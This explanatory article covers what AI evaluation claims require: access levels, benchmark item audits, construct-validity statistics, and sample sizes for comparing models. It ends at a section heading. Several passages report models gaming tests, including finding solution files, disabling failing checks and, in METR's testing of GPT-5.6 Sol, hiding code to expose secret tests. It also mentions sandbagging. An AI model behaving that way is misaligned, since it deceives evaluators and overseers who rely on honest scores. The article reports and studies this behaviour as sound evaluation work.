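# Which AI Evaluation Questions Need the Resources of a Frontier Lab

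## What does an evaluation claim, and what does it take to support the claim?

An AI evaluation is a test whose result people use to support a claim about what an AI system can do, tends to do, or has done. The most familiar form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), evaluate their own models before release. Government institutes, non-profit groups and university researchers also run evaluations, usually with less money and nearly always with less access to the model. Developers consult the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards, as do governments when writing rules.

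Evaluations differ greatly in the resources they need. One researcher can find mistakes in a benchmark's answer key by spending an afternoon reading through the questions, while another evaluation may require a version of the model that the company has never released. To work out what an evaluation needs, it helps to start with the claim rather than the test, because the same test can support one claim well and another hardly at all.

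### One evaluation, from question to conclusion

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined how far the model could get in attacking computer networks on its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the work in enough detail to analyze.

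Evaluators need to decide which property to measure before they choose the tasks. AISI already had a set of capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles in which a model exploits a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across several machines. To measure whether a model can sustain the whole chain, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

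A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of how test conditions affect scores, describes a deliberately simple scaffold. The model gets a command line and Python, summarises its earlier work when the transcript grows too long, and can submit answers repeatedly. AISI's network tests followed a very similar protocol. The model was told whether it had finished the task, but got no hints about partial progress.

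A model may also score low only because it used up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write before the test stops (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit. Most published evaluations stop far earlier. McFadyen and colleagues gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. On some of these benchmarks, including a set of expert-level mathematics problems, scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point.

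Each attempt's score was the number of steps the model completed. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

From those numbers, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided that somebody has already gained access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether it could break into a well-defended system. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats the route from a score to a conclusion as a sequence of inferences that each need their own support, and stresses that even a well-supported claim about ability is not enough to extend a benchmark result to practice. The three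 completed runs establish what happened on the simulated network. The inference that the model could do the same to a small firm relies on the firm's network resembling the simulated one. Whether more small firms will suffer break-ins depends on the behavior of attackers and defenders, which the test did not examine.

### Five kinds of claim

An evaluation may claim that a test measures a particular property, for example that a set of graduate-level science questions measures scientific reasoning. This claim is about the test, not about any model, and it depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. If a model can answer the questions from memory alone, a perfect score is evidence of good memory, not of scientific reasoning. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI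 institutes, recommends defining the property precisely before any testing, justifying the choice of tasks and, where possible, reading the test items by hand. It also warns that evaluators who use automatic scoring may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can mark.

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, averaging 22 steps to 16. Readers tend to take a claim that one model beats another to mean more than a difference between two averages. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined ten benchmarks from public leaderboards and found that in more than half of the comparisons between top models, at least one thing people assume about a winner did not hold: that the gap is big enough to matter, that the lead is consistent across tasks, or that it survives when one dataset is removed. The last two assumptions can't be tested on The Last Ones, because it is a single network and its ranking rests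 on ten attempts per model at one task.

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, provided somebody checks that the success was real. Mythos Preview took over that simulated network in 3 out of 10 attempts, which shows that it can do so, but not that it can do so reliably. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a result a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. The check is needed because models can score without solving the task. NAAIMES lists the ways they do this, such as finding a solution file left in the test environment or disabling a check that fails.

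An evaluation may claim that a model cannot do a particular task. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, which was built around industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure was little evidence of how it would do against industrial systems. In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version could have done it, but anyone who had written "Mythos Preview cannot do this" would soon have had to take it back.

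A justified claim that a model cannot do something sets an upper bound on its capability. Upper bounds are hard to establish because a model that failed might have succeeded with a better scaffold, a bigger budget or further training. How much a failure counts as evidence also depends on where the burden of proof lies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. If a model is presumed harmless, a weak test that finds nothing is enough to keep that presumption in place. The same result can be nearly worthless if the model is presumed dangerous, because the evaluator must then show that the test would very likely have found the danger if it existed.

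Some claims are about what happened during training or internal use. A developer might state that a training run stayed below a declared amount of computation, or that its staff never used an unreleased model with the safeguards off. Questioning the finished model can't settle either claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that would, including training-run records, logs of how the company allocated its computers, and interviews with staff. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) makes the general point that, after an incident, what an investigator can access determines what kind of investigation it is.

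### What goes into an answer

Most evaluations draw on several of the following.

- Judgement and subject expertise. Somebody has to decide what to measure and whether the tasks measure it, and in specialist fields that somebody must know the field. Physicians designed the scoring rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark.
- Paid model use, which grows with the number of tasks, the number of repeat attempts and the length of each attempt. In its work on cyber tasks AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used: each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Ten such increments therefore cost about a thousand times the original budget (2 to the power of 10).
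- Human participants. Some are experts whom evaluators time on the tasks so that a score has something to stand against; AISI did this for over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Others take part in uplift trials, experiments that compare people who have AI help with people who do not.
- Access to the model, which comes in depths.
- Company records: logs, internal test results, incident reports, minutes of meetings, and the people who can explain them.
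- Time before release. An evaluator who finds a danger after the launch has found it too late to affect the launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations; outside testers of one 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a week or less.

Newcomers to the field can easily overrate the machinery on this list and underrate the judgement that evaluation requires. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, while acknowledging that they cannot meet every objective. A method that needs few resources is often the right one, depending on the claim the evaluation has to support.

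### Three depths of access

Researchers commonly describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown, which the table condenses.

| Depth | What the evaluator can see or do | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs; in some arrangements also read the model's written reasoning, test earlier checkpoints, switch off safety filters, or use a helpful-only version (one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests) | Finding out what the model does when asked, and looking for ways round its safeguards |
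| Grey-box | In addition, see the probabilities behind each output token and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data | More precise estimates from fewer samples; drawing out abilities that prompting misses |
| White-box | See and alter all of the model's internal activity, fine-tune it towards any chosen objective, and inspect the safety filters directly | Attacks and probes that work on the internals; a better chance of catching sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test |

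An evaluator can do white-box work without receiving the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluator could work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or could work at the developer's offices.

Papers use the terms "black-box" and "grey-box" differently, which confuses people. Charnock and colleagues classify reading the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. *AI Forensics* distinguishes levels of access by which records an investigator holds, so a business that has the logs of a model it rents, but nothing from inside the model, has grey-box access.

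Researchers also disagree about how much access an evaluator needs. Cen and Alur set black-box access as the minimum and consider full access to the training process often unnecessary. Black-box tests provide evidence from the system's own behaviour, work on differently built systems, and cost less. Charnock and colleagues hold that deeper access makes results more accurate, and that sampling outputs cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs. Much of this disagreement comes from the claims they have in mind. Cen and Alur are mostly thinking of audits against a criterion fixed in advance, such as whether a hiring tool meets a legal standard, while Charnock and colleagues are thinking of dangerous abilities that nobody has yet managed to elicit, where failing to detect one is the more serious error. Cen and Alur also concede that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or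 whether it follows good practice.

### For sale, or by permission

Everything on the list of inputs can be hard to get, but for two quite different reasons.

Some inputs are expensive but available to anyone with the money. An evaluator can buy tokens from a released model, hire virologists or penetration testers, pay participants, and rent computers to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. A large enough grant covers ten attempts per model on several models, even at a hundred million tokens per attempt.

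Other inputs exist only inside the developer, and no amount of funding can secure them unless the company agrees. They include a closed model's weights and helpful-only version, unreleased checkpoints, training logs, and access to a model in the weeks before its launch.

The depth of access an evaluator needs does not determine whether only the developer can provide it. A helpful-only model counts as black-box in Charnock and colleagues' scheme because the evaluator just sends it questions, but only the developer can provide one. Fine-tuning is one level deeper, yet any paying customer has been able to buy it for some models. In AISI's evaluation, running The Last Ones on Opus 4.6, a released model, required tokens and a simulated network. Running it on Mythos Preview also required a checkpoint that Anthropic chose to provide.

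People use "lab-scale" both for experiments that cost as much as a frontier developer can spend and for experiments that cost almost nothing once the developer gives permission. A researcher who hears that a question is lab-scale learns that it is out of reach today, but not whether to apply for a grant or ask the developer for permission.

According to a common view, critiquing benchmarks requires little beyond careful reading, statistical audits of whether a difference in scores is real require a moderate amount of paid model use, and setting upper limits on dangerous capabilities requires the model's weights. On this view, an outsider with a modest budget should stick to critique and statistics, and leave the upper limits to the labs and anyone they give access.

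## What can be learned with few or no model runs?

Researchers can often check, without running any model, whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. They need the test items, the scoring rule, and enough knowledge of the subject to think of other ways a model could have earned its score. These checks take little computing, but they can require substantial other resources. Some of the best-known audits took hundreds of expert reviews, and others needed test items or records of each attempt that only a few organisations hold.

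### How a critique proceeds

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school maths word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a worked example of how to judge construct validity. It suits this purpose because the problems are simple enough for anyone to follow.

The critic first defines the property the benchmark is meant to measure. The GSM8K paper offers its benchmark as a way to probe the "informal reasoning ability" of language models, using problems that need only basic arithmetic. "Reasoning" has no agreed definition, so it helps to say what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer.

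The next step is to list everything else that could produce the score. A model might get a problem right because it worked through the steps, or because it saw the problem during training. It might get one wrong because it misread a sentence, made a multiplication error, or wrote the answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. The GSM8K paper names reading comprehension as part of the difficulty, and describes giving the model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not hide good reasoning.

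The critic then reads the items and the scoring rule against that list, checking whether the answers are right, whether the wording allows a second answer, and where the items came from. The source of the items can matter more than it seems to. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on AIME would not predict how it does with large, awkward numbers.

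Finally, the critic looks for evidence that would distinguish the rival explanations. A model that reasons its way through GSM8K should do about as well on new problems of the same kind, while one that remembers the answers should score lower. When researchers tried this, scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues take as a sign of contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. This step usually takes a few model runs, while the earlier steps take none.

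This kind of analysis seldom shows that a benchmark is worthless. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, and doubt only the broader claim that its results measure "logical reasoning".

### What benchmark papers leave out

GSM8K does rather well here. To assess benchmarks in general, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers filled in a questionnaire about the property the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from it.

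Most papers (78%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some. Only 16% used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test when comparing models. Just over half (53%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

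These figures describe what authors wrote down, which may not reflect how good their benchmarks are. For example, a benchmark may be a decent test of "safety" even if its paper never defines the term. The coding also involved considerable judgement. In a sample of 46 papers, each read by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The conference proceedings also leave out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of those that developers cite most.

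Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. It asks benchmark makers to

- define the property;
- measure that property and nothing else;
- choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks;
- own up to the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
- compare models with proper statistics;
- study the errors models make;
- justify the claim that the test is valid.

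An outsider can apply the same list to somebody else's benchmark, and most of it requires only the benchmark's paper and data. The review needed no help from any developer, but it needed 29 people who knew the field well enough to judge whether a task represented the property in its title.

### Checking the items one by one

A paper can satisfy most of that checklist and still have a faulty answer key. Someone has to go through the items to find out, and in 2026 several organisations did this for benchmarks the field had relied on.

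SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI put together in 2024 from bug reports in open-source software. A model reads the report and edits the code, which must then pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems audited.

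Many of the flawed tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another problem, the report describes one fault, but the tests check for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The true figure for the full set could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The audit was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because it covered hard problems and models tend to pass problems with lenient tests.

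Overly strict tests also helped OpenAI detect contamination. A model that has never seen a problem should fail a test that requires a name the problem never mentions, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced the required parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks.

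OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, and then audited that too. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 broken. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

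The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes are probably undeserved, because the engineers found that the tests for 9.4% of the benchmark checked too little and could let an incomplete fix through. Others may come from good guesses or from memory. Broken tasks can raise or lower a score, and nobody can tell from the total which they did.

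The audit that needed the fewest resources used no model. It examined τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, which have to handle requests such as changing a flight while following company policy. The scoring program compares the booking database at the end with the correct one. In some tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the correct database is unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. Anyone who had downloaded the benchmark and thought to check how such an agent would score could have found this.

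FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems, is the opposite case. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, built and maintains the set, and first estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and a full human review was to follow. By June the figure was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

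Outsiders could not have done this, even with the expertise and time, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, is the only other organisation with access to most of them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all the unpublished problems in the three easier tiers, with solutions to most of them, and a little over half of those in the hardest tier.

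| Benchmark | Who audited it | Expert labour | Result | Could an outsider have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | At least six engineers on each of 138 problems | 59.4% of the 138 flawed | Yes, given money for engineers |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | OpenAI | Five engineers on each of 286 flagged tasks | About 30% of 731 broken | Yes, given money for engineers and tokens |
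| τ-bench, airline tasks | Zhu, Jin and colleagues | One good question | An agent that does nothing passes 38% | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Human review after an AI-assisted one | Errors in 42% | No, apart from twelve public problems |

### What the audits cost

Finding one broken item is quick, but determining how many are broken takes far more work. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems requires at least 828 reviews, and having five review each of 286 requires 1,430. If a review takes an hour, which is a guess and perhaps a low one, one engineer would need about five months of full-time work for the first set and more than eight for the second. Careful screening when a benchmark is built does not remove the need for later review. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to weed out unfair tests, but flawed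 problems still got through.

An outside group could buy that labour, and would need less of it. Checking fifty problems drawn at random would give a rough error rate for the entire benchmark, which OpenAI's selection of hard problems cannot give. An outside audit is also useful because a developer has an interest in the result when it audits tests on which its own models compete. Epoch AI has done its own review of this benchmark, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

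The same money buys less checking with FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. For some problems, probably only a few people could spot a subtle mistake in the answer, and most of them are busy with other work.

Small teams can increasingly pay for AI models to do part of the careful reading, with experts confirming what the models flag. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 7% to 42% after models were used in the search. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found its agents more cautious than the engineers, but the two agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases that the agents had flagged. The engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming a first opinion, so this agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. An audit done this way requires some model runs, but it costs far less than a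 thousand hours of engineers' time.

Private test items are the harder obstacle, because there is a good reason to keep them private. Everything in SWE-bench Verified was public, so any outsider could check it, but models could also memorise it. After its first audit, OpenAI called for more benchmarks that experts write privately. If the field follows that advice, scores will suffer less from contamination, but outside critics will have less to read. A benchmark owner could ease the problem by letting a few independent experts see the items under a promise of secrecy, but critics would then need permission, which this kind of work was not supposed to require.

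Correcting a benchmark does not always change which models rank highest. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports Epoch AI's finding that scores rose across the board on the corrected problems while the ranking of models stayed similar. This would be expected if most of the errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong and affected all models about equally. The old scores were therefore probably good enough for picking the best model, but they were much too low as estimates of the share of such problems AI could solve.

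### Learning from scores that others have paid for

Item audits examine one benchmark at a time. Without examining the items, researchers can also use the published scores of many models on many benchmarks to check whether the pattern of scores is consistent with the tests measuring what their makers say they measure.

Suppose two benchmarks are both meant to test mathematics. Models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. The benchmarks also need discriminant validity, meaning that their scores correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other subjects. If they correlate just as strongly with scores on a geography quiz, they are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

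Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, sets out the standard way to put this into numbers, the latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities. L is a table of weights for how strongly each ability affects each benchmark score, and e is error from sources such as a wrong answer key or a confusingly worded question. The analyst estimates L from the scores of many models. If the mathematics benchmarks all have large weights on one ability and the geography quiz has a small one, that supports the claim that the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability.

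This is difficult with language models because bigger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns describes an earlier attempt by Ilić and Gignac, who had scores for 591 models and tried to sort the tests by categories borrowed from theories of human intelligence. The categories did not fit, and a single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. In a smaller study of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found a factor they labelled "comprehension", which had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. A factor that looks like an ability may therefore mostly reflect model size.

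Observational scaling laws, a method from computer science, summarize each model's benchmark scores as a few numbers that estimate its abilities, then use those numbers to predict performance on new tasks. The method doesn't account for error in the scores, so a benchmark's faulty questions affect the ability estimates.

Kearns combines the two approaches in his "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, allowing for error in the scores. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection of scores for open-weight models. The dominant factor that had been a proxy for model size disappeared. His model fitted the data better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise needless complexity, and it predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than the scaling-law method.

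This method costs little because others have already paid for the model runs, but it has limits that more money would not remove. It uses each model's size, which developers of closed models mostly keep secret, so it works best on the models least relevant to questions about the frontier. Averaging over many tests also cancels out errors peculiar to each test, but not errors they share. For example, if the same training data contained the answers to five mathematics benchmarks, scores on all five would agree closely. A good fit is some evidence that a group of tests has something in common, but someone still has to read the test items to work out what it is.

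### Three answers from one set of attempts

Sometimes the dispute is over how to count an attempt, and that choice can matter more than any amount of further testing. A clear recent case comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time.

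METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

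METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval is much wider (13 to 11,400 hours) because excluding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

All of these figures come from the same attempts, but how the model compares with its rivals depends on which one is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

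The right count depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether the model will do long jobs as instructed should count cheating as failure. For a claim about what the model can do, neither simple rule works well, because a model that stole the answer hasn't shown whether it could solve the task honestly. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

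An outsider could recompute the time horizon under a fourth rule in an afternoon on a laptop, for example by dropping every task in which any model has ever cheated, or by disagreeing with METR about whether a particular trick broke the rules. But this requires the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model did in each attempt, or at least a label for every attempt. A published average is not enough. Epoch AI lets anyone read the logs of models' attempts at its public FrontierMath problems, but there are only a few of these. METR did its work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before it answers, where a plan to cheat may be easier to see than in the final code. A critic without these records can point out, as METR already did, that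 the answer depends on the scoring rule.

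## How much model use does it take to tell whether a score difference is real?

Suppose one model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and another answers 83%. Even if the questions and scoring are sound, the second model may be no better than the first, as the benchmark may just happen to contain questions that suit it. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed include no check for this. On question-and-answer benchmarks, the check often takes only a few hundred dollars of model use, and sometimes none if somebody has published the results for each question.

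### The error on one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard methods of other experimental sciences to language-model benchmarks. The starting point is to treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. What people want to know is how the model would score on the whole pool. Its score on the benchmark is an estimate of that, with a typical error, called the standard error, of

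SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this comes to 1.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, here 76.5% to 83.5%. Intervals built this way should contain the true score 95% of the time. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

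The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Some newer benchmarks are too small for this to hold. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks, and some others have 20 or fewer. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. If a model gets every question wrong, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to get one right.

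Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible value of the true success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. Both take a few lines of code and no extra model runs.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can work out how many questions it needs:

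n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the gap to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%.

If the two models answer different sets of questions, their variances add. For scores of 80% and 83%, the summed variance V is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.30, and the difference d is 0.03. Each model then needs to answer about 2,600 questions.

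If both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, V falls to about 0.15 and the test needs about 1,300 questions. That correlation is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks V was close to p(1 − p), the value a correlation of 0.5 gives when the two scores are similar.

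Running two models on 1,300 questions at 5,000 output tokens per answer takes 13 million tokens, which cost $260 at $20 per million. The unpaired version would cost twice as much. A paired test requires both models' results on every question, so a critic who has only two published averages must either use the weaker unpaired test or pay to run the models again.

Miller's example, which also uses a 3-point gap and 80% power, requires 969 questions, and Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The example leaves out run-to-run noise and contains an arithmetic error. Two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not the paper's 1/9. Correcting this lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. Real benchmarks have run-to-run noise, though, so 1,000 questions is still too few for many comparisons.

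### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Often they are not, because several questions share a passage of text, or one question appears in ten languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong.

Clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, account for this by adding a term for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, those 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

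Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of using fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each grade-school maths problem by filling in a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for ten variants each of ten templates. The usual confidence interval was the same width for both, so with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu used a small mathematics model, and the effect might be smaller for a stronger one that rarely fails any variant.

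Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects give about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu also found that drawing tasks from only a few projects makes a typical new system's score less precise by an amount that can be predicted, usually within a few percent, from the public results of ten earlier systems. A team can therefore plan this part of an evaluation without paying for any runs.

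### What repeated runs can fix

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The variance in the formula therefore has two parts:

V = V(questions) + V(runs)/K

where K is the number of times each model answers each question. Repeats shrink the second part. They do nothing to the first, which comes from having these particular questions and not others. In Miller's example of a 198-question benchmark, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5 (or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the slip corrected). Endless repeats would never get it below 5.7.

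On a 500-question benchmark, with one answer per question, a paired test can reliably detect a gap of about 4.9 points. Sampling more answers per question can make a 3-point gap detectable, but not if the questions account for more than about 38% of V. The remaining variance is then too large even when the evaluator has averaged away all the run-to-run noise.

Wang's measurements suggest that the choice of questions often accounts for less of the variance. On MATH-500, a 500-question mathematics benchmark, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from run-to-run noise, so the choice of questions contributed less than a fifth of the total variance. With that split, five answers per question from each model would be enough to detect a 3-point gap, for about $500 at the prices above. Wang also compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified,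 starting from the same model. With one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

It is easiest to tell whether a score difference is real when the two models differ only in a training detail. When models disagree more about which questions are hard, more variance comes from the questions, and repeats don't reduce it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, doesn't help either. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, a low temperature reduced the noise between runs but increased the noise between questions, leaving the total about the same. With enough repeats, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant, so someone still has to decide how big a gap would matter.

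Small teams can afford this kind of work. For *Do repetitions matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025; cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026), a team wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish and tested models on them repeatedly to find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs. Rankings from a single run were unstable. Averaging two runs removed most of the instability, and a third mainly narrowed the error bars a little. The results of the comparisons between models that the team had planned in advance held up even where ranks changed. Excluding salaries, the benchmark cost about $2,040, of which $290 went to computing and the rest to prizes. The team estimates that three full-time people would need three to four months to do the same. Other benchmarks may need more than two runs, so a small pilot should come first. Repeats cost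 far more for agents, which can work for hours on one task.

*MGSM-Pro* (2026) arrived at a higher number for a multilingual maths test, but it gave models several versions of each question instead of repeating the same one. Four of the top ten models still changed rank when the number of versions rose from three to five, while going from five to ten changed little. New versions vary the questions as well as the run, so it isn't surprising that scores took longer to settle.

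An AI model used as a grader adds its own noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested 15 expected results of the form "model A beats model B" by having several AI judges grade each comparison ten times. Only 8 of the 15 results held up under every judge, while 12 held up under the main judge, so an evaluator who runs one judge many times will miss much of this noise.

### When a model never succeeds

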